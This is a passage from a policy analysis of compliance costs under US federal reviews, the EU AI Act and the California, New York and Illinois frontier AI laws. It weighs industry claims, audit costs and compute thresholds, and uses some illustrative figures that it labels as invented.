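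The disadvantage also seems narrower than the letter suggests. The framework reportedly exempts open models and leaves out most less advanced closed ones, so their developers would gain little from reading it beyond confirming that they are exempt. The company most at risk is a small developer with a closed model near the frontier and no invitation to the briefings. The framework is voluntary, so that developer could legally skip the review, but it might not feel safe doing so after what happened to Anthropic.

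Secrecy could also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the September letter, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The Biden-era reporting proposal did put its thresholds, deadlines and estimated hours out for public comment.

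The government has said little in reply. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons, though TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that it has defended confidentiality for some aspects of the evaluation. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the list of participants and the terms, and later sued them for faster disclosure. Protect Democracy told the court that the National Cyber Director's office had said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records.

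Public information about the tests has also become scarcer. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without start and finish dates for each review, outsiders can't tell how often the government's testing ends before the developer's own.

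### The European Union since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its power to demand access to models. This power does not require companies to get a licence before release, so a demand would delay a release only if the company chose to wait while it responded, or if the Commission ordered an urgent interim measure.

The American reporting on federal reviews doesn't cover the Commission's use of this power, and CSIS's comparison of the two systems ends in June 2026, before enforcement began. Neither shows whether the Commission has delayed a launch, so any figure for the cost of European delays would be a guess at this stage.

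Future claims about such delays will need careful checking, because European customers can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to EU law. Europeans lost Fable 5 on 12 June because of an American export order, and most of them waited for GPT-5.6 because US officials were still examining it. A late European launch is evidence about the AI Act only if the model came out earlier elsewhere and the developer cites the Act as the reason. Even then, the developer might be blaming the Act for a delay it would have chosen anyway for commercial reasons.

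The two systems could also conflict. Conner considers it an open question whether the federal framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could have to choose between breaking its terms with the US government and risking an EU fine. Delaying the European launch might be the easiest way to avoid both. The EU declined to comment when Axios asked about early access for foreign governments.

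### What follows for California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a government test before release, so they delay a release only if the developer's transparency report is late. The 13 days lost on GPT-5.6 were due to government testing and aren't evidence of delay under either law.

The federal cases are more relevant to proposals that would go further, such as a state requirement that officials test each frontier model. Judging by GPT-5.6, the wait could cost a leading developer tens of millions of dollars when the procedure is new and the government begins late. Google, however, gave early access to its model with no reported delay. Two cases can't establish an average, and both companies are large enough to send experts to Washington at short notice.

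Astra is the closer parallel to the state laws because OpenAI held it back under its own written policy. If a large developer promises, in the framework it publishes under those laws, to hold a model until its safeguards are ready, the states can enforce that promise, and the law could then delay a release. The law would add to the developer's costs only if the developer would otherwise have broken or weakened the promise. OpenAI made its promise years before either law took effect, and cited its own policy as the reason for holding Astra back.

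## What companies and trade groups say about the burden

Companies and trade groups know more than outsiders about what compliance involves, but they also want lawmakers to change the rules. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence of cost than records of hours worked or releases postponed. A statement is most useful when it answers four questions:

- Which duty in the final law causes the cost?
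- Does that duty apply to the developer in question?
- How much would the developer pay?
- How much of that would it have spent anyway?

Few statements about SB 53 or the RAISE Act answer more than two.

### Claims about start-ups

The most common complaint is that these laws hurt small companies. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest companies (Project Liberty, 2025). The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, said in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that regulating models state by state would hurt "Little Tech". A month later, its executive director wrote of "disproportionate burdens" on start-ups and small businesses in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (Day, 2025).

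Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never come near the 10^26 FLOP at which SB 53's duties begin. A start-up that passes that threshold but has revenue of $500 million or less has only the shorter list of duties, which doesn't include a safety framework or risk summaries.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two executives at Andreessen Horowitz, make the fullest version of the complaint in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle safety protocols, tests and disclosures, but that these are onerous for a company without a general counsel. They say a small developer can't easily pass the cost on, because many AI products are free and larger rivals can afford to hold their prices. They add that it can't easily leave a state, because other people may use its model there without its knowledge.

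Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is partly legal. US courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, so the size of the burden matters. Yet Perault and Ramaswamy don't estimate what any AI developer would pay. The only sum they cite for an AI bill is for a different California bill, which might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

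A law can also hurt companies it exempts. If a large developer stopped publishing open models because of the rules, start-ups that build on those models would have to pay for an alternative. This is a better argument than the one about paperwork because it doesn't depend on start-ups having duties of their own. But SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow a developer to publish an open model as soon as it has posted its transparency report, so start-ups would be harmed only if large developers gave up open models for a fairly small saving.

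Some widely repeated claims about start-ups predate both laws. The National Venture Capital Association wrote in *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that compliance has an "outsized impact" on small teams and would drive developers out of California. Even a good estimate of SB 1047's burden would be little help in estimating SB 53's, because SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, was much more demanding. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it would have required shutdown mechanisms and third-party audits, and would have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

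All these claims come from investors and lobbyists. A small developer's own record of the hours it spent would be much better evidence.

### Claims by large developers and their trade groups

Groups that represent larger companies made nearly the opposite complaint, that SB 53 concentrated on large developers and left out others whose models might be just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly told legislators that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) made the same criticism of both states.

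There is a reasonable safety argument for extending the duties to smaller companies, since one of them could train a dangerous model. But the change would also suit CCIA's members, which include some of the world's largest technology companies, because their smaller rivals would have the same duties. It would also make the start-up lobby's complaint true. Legislators could satisfy both groups only by dropping the duties.

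Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, argued in a letter reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee that SB 53's safety framework would require "an impractical level of detailed planning" and divert start-ups' resources from innovation. The final law does require a framework, but only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The group also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which isn't in the final law.

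One of the letter's other objections does apply to the final text. A developer may redact trade secrets from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Chamber of Progress feared that these descriptions could themselves reveal business strategy or security weaknesses. The law reduces this risk by requiring a description only to the extent that the reasons for the redaction allow. Any remaining harm would be a loss of competitive advantage, which an estimate based on staff hours would not include.

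In Europe, developers showed their views by deciding whether to sign the Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The rules cover Meta, but Kaplan gave no cost and named no particular measure in his statement. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the Act's requirements, which limits what they save by refusing.

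xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The chapter it accepted contains the safety framework, the Model Report and the access for outside evaluators, so xAI's partial signature is no evidence that those duties cost too much. If anything, it suggests that xAI found them tolerable.

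### Endorsements and replies

Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. On existing spending, Anthropic pointed to the safety policy and system cards it had published before the law. It approved of the exemptions for smaller companies and said the law would create "a level playing field".

OpenAI changed its position on state AI safety rules. In 2025 it wrote to California's governor that companies should count as complying with state rules if they met federal or European standards, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that by May 2026 OpenAI had endorsed the shared approach of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an idea it called "reverse federalism".

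The Secure AI Project and the other advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 claimed even less burden than Anthropic did. They wrote that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" and that its demands on large ones were minimal compared with their voluntary practice. The first claim is slightly wrong, since a small company that passes 10^26 FLOP does have duties. Their letter was also partly out of date, since in it they praised a power for the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" that legislators had already removed.

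The table applies the four questions to five of these statements.

| Statement | Names a duty in the final law? | Concerns a developer that has the duty? | Gives a cost per developer? | Allows for existing spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress on SB 53 | Yes, along with an abandoned threshold | Partly; its start-ups are exempt from the framework | No | No |
| Perault and Ramaswamy on the RAISE Act | Partly; legislators later rewrote the bill | Mostly not | No | No |
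| CCIA on both laws | Partly; incident deadlines and redactions remain | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic on SB 53 | Yes | Yes, itself | No | Yes |
| Secure AI Project on SB 53 | Yes | Yes, but it overlooks small frontier developers | No | Yes |

Supporters' claims about existing spending are stronger, and the published frameworks and system cards described earlier partly confirm them. Neither side gives a cost figure, though Anthropic could presumably calculate its own costs.

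Both sides also have commercial motives. A company that already pays for safety tests gains when the law makes its rivals pay too. But under SB 53, the rivals that would have to spend more are mainly other large developers that had done less testing, such as xAI and Meta. The law exempts nearly all start-ups, so it gives Anthropic little protection from them. That makes a large company's endorsement less suspect than it would be if the full duties applied to everyone.

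Andreessen Horowitz earns money when start-ups grow, and some of them may eventually cross the thresholds. The firm therefore has a reason to oppose rules that don't yet affect those start-ups, and to describe future costs as present ones. The bill's sponsors wanted it to pass, so they had a reason to play down its cost.

Latham & Watkins wrote in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that developers already prepared for California's and New York's laws would need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's new law for more than a year. This is better evidence of a small burden than a sponsor's assurance, because law firms sell compliance advice and gain little by telling clients that a law requires hardly any work. Like the sponsor's assurance, though, it includes no cost figure.

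### Objections to provisions that legislators later removed

Many of the strongest objections fairly described the bills at the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, and New York's governor negotiated similar cuts to the RAISE Act. The table shows the changes that matter most for cost.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text |
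|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, SB 53 | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties, SB 53 | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty, SB 53 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use, SB 53 | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalties, RAISE Act | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Thresholds, RAISE Act | Based partly on training costs | 10^26 FLOP, with $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
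| Release of risky models, RAISE Act | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |

The changes to New York's thresholds matter most to start-ups. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* described the earlier bill as covering models that cost about $100 million to train, and some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. Legislators had also amended it to cover distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Start-ups often use distillation because it is cheap, so they had more reason to worry about that bill than the law that replaced it.

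Perault and Ramaswamy feared the ban on risky releases most. They thought that being unable to release a model could cost a small developer far more than any paperwork. Their reasoning was sound, since the cost of delay under a ban would have had no limit, but New York removed the ban.

Some objections still apply after the changes. New York's deadline for incident reports remains much shorter than California's, a difference CCIA criticised in 2025. The RAISE Act also still covers models that operate only partly in New York, so a developer in Texas can have duties there because of what its customers do. These costs are much smaller than the ones that made the earlier bills controversial.

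CCIA argued in October 2025 that an audit requirement would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". Neither California nor New York required an audit at the time, but Illinois enacted a requirement nine months later. CCIA also said that the EU's Code lets developers choose internal assessments instead of external ones, but the Code allows this only in the two exceptional cases described earlier.

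### Whether several laws multiply the cost

Opponents often warn of a "patchwork", meaning dozens of state laws that each require separate work. The American Innovators Network spoke of 50 compliance regimes. So far three states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models, and their texts are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one core template. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated on purpose.

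The third law is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as the other two. The table compares the documents a large developer must produce under the three state laws and the EU's Code.

| Document | What the developer can reuse | What it must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | The same seven items satisfy all three states | Write the EU's much longer Model Report |
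| Risk summaries for each release | One text for all three states | Provide a machine-readable version for Illinois |
| Safety framework | One text on the same ten topics, written to New York's stricter wording | Prepare a fuller, confidential version for the EU |
| Summary of risks from internal use | One text for all three states | File it separately in each state |
| Critical incident report | The same facts for all three states | File with four state offices, and check the EU's different definitions and deadlines |
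| Disclosure statement | Nearly the same contents in New York and Illinois | List the offices in each state; renew every year in Illinois and every two years in New York |
| Independent audit | Existing test results and records, as evidence | Commission an audit for Illinois every year |

A developer can write five of the seven documents once for all three states, although two of those five need separate filings. It can use most of the disclosure statement in two states, and only the audit is entirely new.

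Suppose that complying with California's law takes a large developer 1,000 hours in the first year, as in the earlier example, and that New York and Illinois each add 150 hours for checking differences and filing. These figures are invented. At $148 an hour, the total for the three states is $192,400, about 57% less than the $444,000 it would cost to start again in each state. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

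Fees don't shrink in this way, because New York and Illinois each charge large developers for the cost of running their programmes, and paying one state doesn't reduce the other's fee. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year administering and enforcing SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee. If New York and Illinois each spent that much and ten developers split the total equally, each developer would pay $400,000 a year, about twice the cost of the paperwork.

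Complying with the EU's rules adds far more work than complying with another US state's, because the EU's Model Report must set out the evidence in full, while the states ask for summaries. A developer can take most of what the states need from its EU documents, but preparing the state documents first still leaves most of the EU work to do. Claims about duplication are therefore more convincing when they concern the EU and the United States together than the three states alone.

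Perault and Ramaswamy complain that a developer can't limit a disclosure to the risks in a single state. That is true, but for the same reason, one disclosure can serve several states.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. When Reason Foundation raised it in 2025, New York's thresholds did differ from California's, and a Michigan bill would have covered any company that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. If ten states used ten different thresholds, lawyers would have to check each model against all of them. The current laws could also diverge, because California will review its definitions every year and New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

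Reason Foundation, which generally favours lighter regulation, accepted SB 53 as a possible model for other states. Its main worry about the paperwork was that companies could end up filing quarterly summaries of internal risks as a formality, even when nothing had changed. SB 53 makes this less likely by letting a developer choose another reasonable schedule.

States could also save developers some filing. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states securely exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Developers would still have to report to each state, but sharing would make a single filing easier to arrange if legislators later allowed one.

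### When a federal standard can replace state duties

All three state laws let a developer follow a federal standard instead of some state rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. The developer then declares that it will follow that standard. The state treats the developer as complying as long as it does so, but a violation of the federal standard also violates the state law.

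In California and New York, the clause covers only critical incident reports. A developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send summaries of internal risks, however strict the federal rules were. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, a developer must also send New York a copy of each federal incident report when it files the report.

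Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's clause broader because it extends to the framework and audit duties, but the clause is also harder to use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the state designate a federal standard only if that standard has equivalent rules on incident reports, addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own.

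If Congress required developers to report critical incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours but didn't require audits, California and New York could accept the federal report, and a developer would only have to send New York a copy. Illinois could not designate the federal law at all, so the developer would still have to file a separate incident report there.

For now, these clauses save developers little or nothing. The federal review of models that began in 2026 is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins suggests that a federal framework could meet Illinois's requirements if it added requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. None of the clauses accepts European standards, so signing the EU's Code doesn't release a company from any state duty, and OpenAI got only part of what it asked for in 2025.

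A federal law could also override the state laws completely. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would do this and create a national version of the states' approach. Dunne explains that the bill would require large developers to be audited by organisations that CAISI licenses. A single national law would end duplication among the states, but large developers would still have to pay for an audit.

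### The Illinois audit

The audit is the clearest recent addition to large developers' duties in the United States. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Illinois's bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, because developers will no longer be the only ones vouching for their compliance.

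From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days from the day it first qualifies. The duty to publish a safety framework in Illinois also starts on 1 January 2028. The disclosure statement and fee apply from January 2027.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the main section of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, which covers the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The audit doesn't cover the rules on incident reports or whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, but the auditor may need to examine the model closely to check whether a promised test took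 place.

The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The final report must describe any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

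The Illinois audit examines a company's conduct once a year, while the outside evaluation in the EU's Code tests a particular model before release. Neither can replace the other, though an auditor could use the evaluator's report as evidence. Releases don't have to wait for the Illinois audit, so it adds no direct cost from delay.

The Act doesn't set a price for the audit. It allows the company to pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The table gives a rough range based on The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day for an expert evaluator, with invented team sizes and durations.

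| Audit | Working days | Cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $70 billion in operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people for 20 days | 60 | $180,000 | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 5 people for 60 days | 300 | $900,000 | 0.18% | 0.001% |
| 10 people for 120 days | 1,200 | $3.6 million | 0.72% | 0.005% |

The $70 billion is roughly Anthropic's yearly operating cost at its third-quarter 2026 rate. For a company of that size, even the longest audit is a very small expense. It would be a noticeable expense for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, especially one losing money. These figures leave out the time the developer's own staff must spend finding records, answering questions and supervising access.

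Auditors may charge more than $3,000 a day at first. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build that expertise. If only a handful of firms qualify and every large developer needs an auditor in the same year, developers will have to compete for them.

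The price of an audit will also depend on what each company has promised. An auditor can check a vague framework quickly but needs much longer for one with precise thresholds and dozens of required tests. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" limits how vague a shared framework can be.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already done some of the preparation, because they let outside assessors work inside their companies and have procedures for giving them access to sensitive material. But those assessors don't certify compliance with a statute, and companies without such arrangements will have to create them. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty could be cheaper than the longest audit in the table, but a company that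 chose to pay it would be openly breaking the law, and the Attorney General could sue again the following year.

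## Developers close to the thresholds

The audits and fees described above apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about small laboratories applies only to companies that train a very large model with little money, and these are scarce because training is expensive. A developer enters the EU's top tier by compute with a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at the rental price assumed earlier, $2 an hour for each chip. The state laws impose no duties until a run reaches 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $139 million at the same price.

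### Counting the models

Nearly all the public counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, only two companies, neither of them small, had exceeded the compute threshold in the state laws. Brookings likewise expected SB 53 to apply to "only a handful of actors".

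These are estimates, because most developers keep their training compute secret. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly well. The usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure.

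For models with no published details, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. To check the method, it removed known models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

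Errors of that size matter a great deal near a threshold. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it marked the Claude figure as speculative. In CSIS's later count, GPT-4.5 was one of three models above 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 was not. Epoch's list also had 33 models at or above 10^25, while CSIS counted about eighteen. Part of the gap may come from models such as OpenAI's o3, which Epoch included without a compute figure because the developer's resources made a large training run likely. Epoch named another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently exclude.

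### Leading models below the state threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic published a rare first-hand figure for training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. There, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from outside the companies, lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models.

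Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough, and "most" implies that some Claude models passed that threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies model by model, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models in California without publishing one. It publishes system cards anyway. A company that used the same efficient methods for all its models and never passed 10^26 would have no duties under either state law, even with revenue in the tens of billions.

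A small laboratory with good training methods can build a strong model and stay below the state's threshold. The law then costs the laboratory nothing, which weakens the complaint that the law is a burden. But the state also learns nothing about the model, and that weakens the safety case for the threshold.

### Which developers are in each position

The table sorts developers by the most recent estimates from Epoch and CSIS, or by figures the developers published. Many of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models from the same companies may belong in a higher row.

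| Position | Developers | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | xAI, OpenAI, probably Anthropic | EU top tier and all state duties |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $500 million or less | None publicly known | EU top tier and the short state list |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, large company or part of one | Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | EU top tier only |
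| At or above 10^25 FLOP but below 10^26, independent AI company | Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection | EU top tier only |
| Below 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek, Moonshot, 01.AI | Neither, unless the EU designates a model |

The EU's rules apply to these companies only for models they place on the EU market. Google is missing because Epoch had no compute figures for its later Gemini models, so it could belong in either of the two groups of large companies.

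#### Above 10^26 with little revenue

When opponents of the state laws talk about start-ups, they have this kind of company in mind, but nobody has publicly identified one. xAI came close in February 2025, when it released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. xAI was then a young company with modest sales, but a month later it merged with the social network X, whose revenue was far above $500 million.

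The most likely future candidates are start-ups that have raised a lot of money but have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI had each raised $2 billion or more by the end of 2025. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 7% of $2 billion. None of the three appears on Epoch's list, though a company that publishes nothing could cross the compute threshold without outsiders noticing. If one did, it would have only the short list of state duties, because the state laws' financial test is based on revenue, not money raised.

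#### Covered in the EU only

Mistral, based in Paris, is the clearest example of a smaller developer with serious duties. It is the only European company on Epoch's list. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. If the first estimate is about 10% too high, Mistral Large falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Both models came out in 2024, so the EU's compliance deadline for them is August 2027. Mistral has signed the Code of Practice.

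Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, has two models on the list. Epoch is fairly confident in its estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4, and less confident in its estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for GLM-4-Plus. The American company Inflection reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in 2023, which is almost exactly the threshold, and the Act's presumption applies only above it. Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft in 2024, so it is a poor example of a growing laboratory that the rules might hold back.

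The independent companies account for six of the 33 models. The rest belong to companies that could pay for compliance many times over, including the Saudi oil company Aramco.

#### Just below the EU's line

Some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models were trained with well under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, comes to 3.0 × 10^24. 01.AI's Yi Lightning was closer to the threshold, and Epoch described it as just under 10^25.

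Publishing the weights wouldn't exempt these companies if they crossed the threshold. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from some basic documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that tripled its training compute and offered the resulting model in Europe would have the same duties as OpenAI.

### How a developer crosses a line

A developer can enter a higher tier without starting a larger training run, because the compute count is cumulative. Suppose a start-up uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, then 1.5 × 10^25 on each of two rounds of reinforcement learning. The second round brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the start-up becomes a frontier developer by upgrading its existing model.

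This will happen more often as later training grows. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning and into generating artificial training data with other models. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute spent on such data towards the EU threshold. SB 53's definition doesn't mention it, so a developer could plausibly be over 10^26 by one method of counting and under it by another. Engineers and lawyers have to spend some time resolving this, even at a company that turns out to have no duties.

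SB 53 is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a ten-person start-up fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The cumulative count could cover only the start-up's own compute, or it could also include the original compute, which would make the start-up a frontier developer. In that case, the start-up would have the short list of duties and could copy most of the facts from the original developer's report.

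The EU has a clearer test. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model ordinarily becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $18 million at the assumed rental price. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.6 million. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less than either, so nearly all start-ups that adapt other companies' models stay outside the top tier.

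A developer can also cross a threshold through revenue. The $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that passes that amount in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 and can use the months in between to prepare. A takeover allows less time. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a laboratory that has trained a frontier model and had $30 million in sales, the laboratory immediately has an affiliate above the threshold. A minority investment doesn't have this effect unless it gives the investor control.

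A developer can also fall back below the revenue threshold after a bad year and no longer have the heavier duties. It cannot fall back below the compute threshold, because that test asks whether a company "has trained" a model using that much compute, which stays true whatever the company does later.

#### Designation

In the EU, a developer can enter the top tier without passing 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its test results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A small company with an efficient, popular model could therefore face the full set of duties. A developer can ask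 the Commission to reconsider a designation, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

California considered something similar in a draft of SB 53. Under the draft, which CSIS quotes, the Attorney General would have reported to the legislature if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required new legislation. The final SB 53 gives officials no power to designate a model, so a small developer in California can tell from its own compute records and financial accounts whether it meets the law's thresholds.

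### Concessions for smaller companies

The state laws accommodate smaller developers mainly by exempting them from some duties. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to produce basic transparency reports, report incidents and, in California, follow the whistleblower rules. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, legislators added a revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

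The Code of Practice keeps the duties but states that small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, should have simplified ways of complying, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. These companies can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. But the Code contains no reduced set of commitments for them, so a small signatory still has to prepare a safety framework and a Model Report. It must also negotiate any simplification with the regulator, and the uncertainty is itself a burden for a company with one lawyer.

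Under the EU's general definitions, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. For a small mid-cap, the limits are 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a start-up with 100 staff, hardly any sales and €1 billion in the bank can qualify. A company that has outgrown these limits, such as a developer with 900 employees and modest sales, doesn't get the concession even if it is still much smaller than Google.

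In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending to small mid-caps several concessions that the AI Act had reserved for smaller firms. The main ones, simpler technical documentation and lower ceilings on fines, concern AI systems and do little for a developer of a top-tier model. The maximum fine for small companies that break the rules on AI systems is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while for developers of general-purpose models it is whichever is higher.

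### One bill for three laboratories

Suppose that meeting every duty costs $3 million a year:

- $1.5 million for the EU's rules, which is more than The Future Society's €981,000 for a model of 10^25 FLOP, to allow for what that estimate left out
- $200,000 for paperwork in California, New York and Illinois, close to the earlier example
- $400,000 for fees in New York and Illinois
- $900,000 for the Illinois audit, the middle case in the earlier table

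The first laboratory has $20 million a year to spend, the second $400 million and the third $20 billion. Only the third has more than $500 million in revenue. All three sell in Europe and the three states. The amounts exclude the cost of any delay.

| Yearly spending | Every duty applies | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3 million | 15% |
| $400 million | $3 million | 0.75% |
| $20 billion | $3 million | 0.015% |

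If the rules worked this way, the start-up lobby would be right. The smallest laboratory would pay 15% of its budget, a thousand times the share the largest would pay, and that 15% might equal the salaries of a dozen engineers.

The next table includes only the duties that apply to each laboratory, given the size of its largest model. The smallest laboratory appears twice because its duties depend heavily on whether it can reach 10^25 FLOP.

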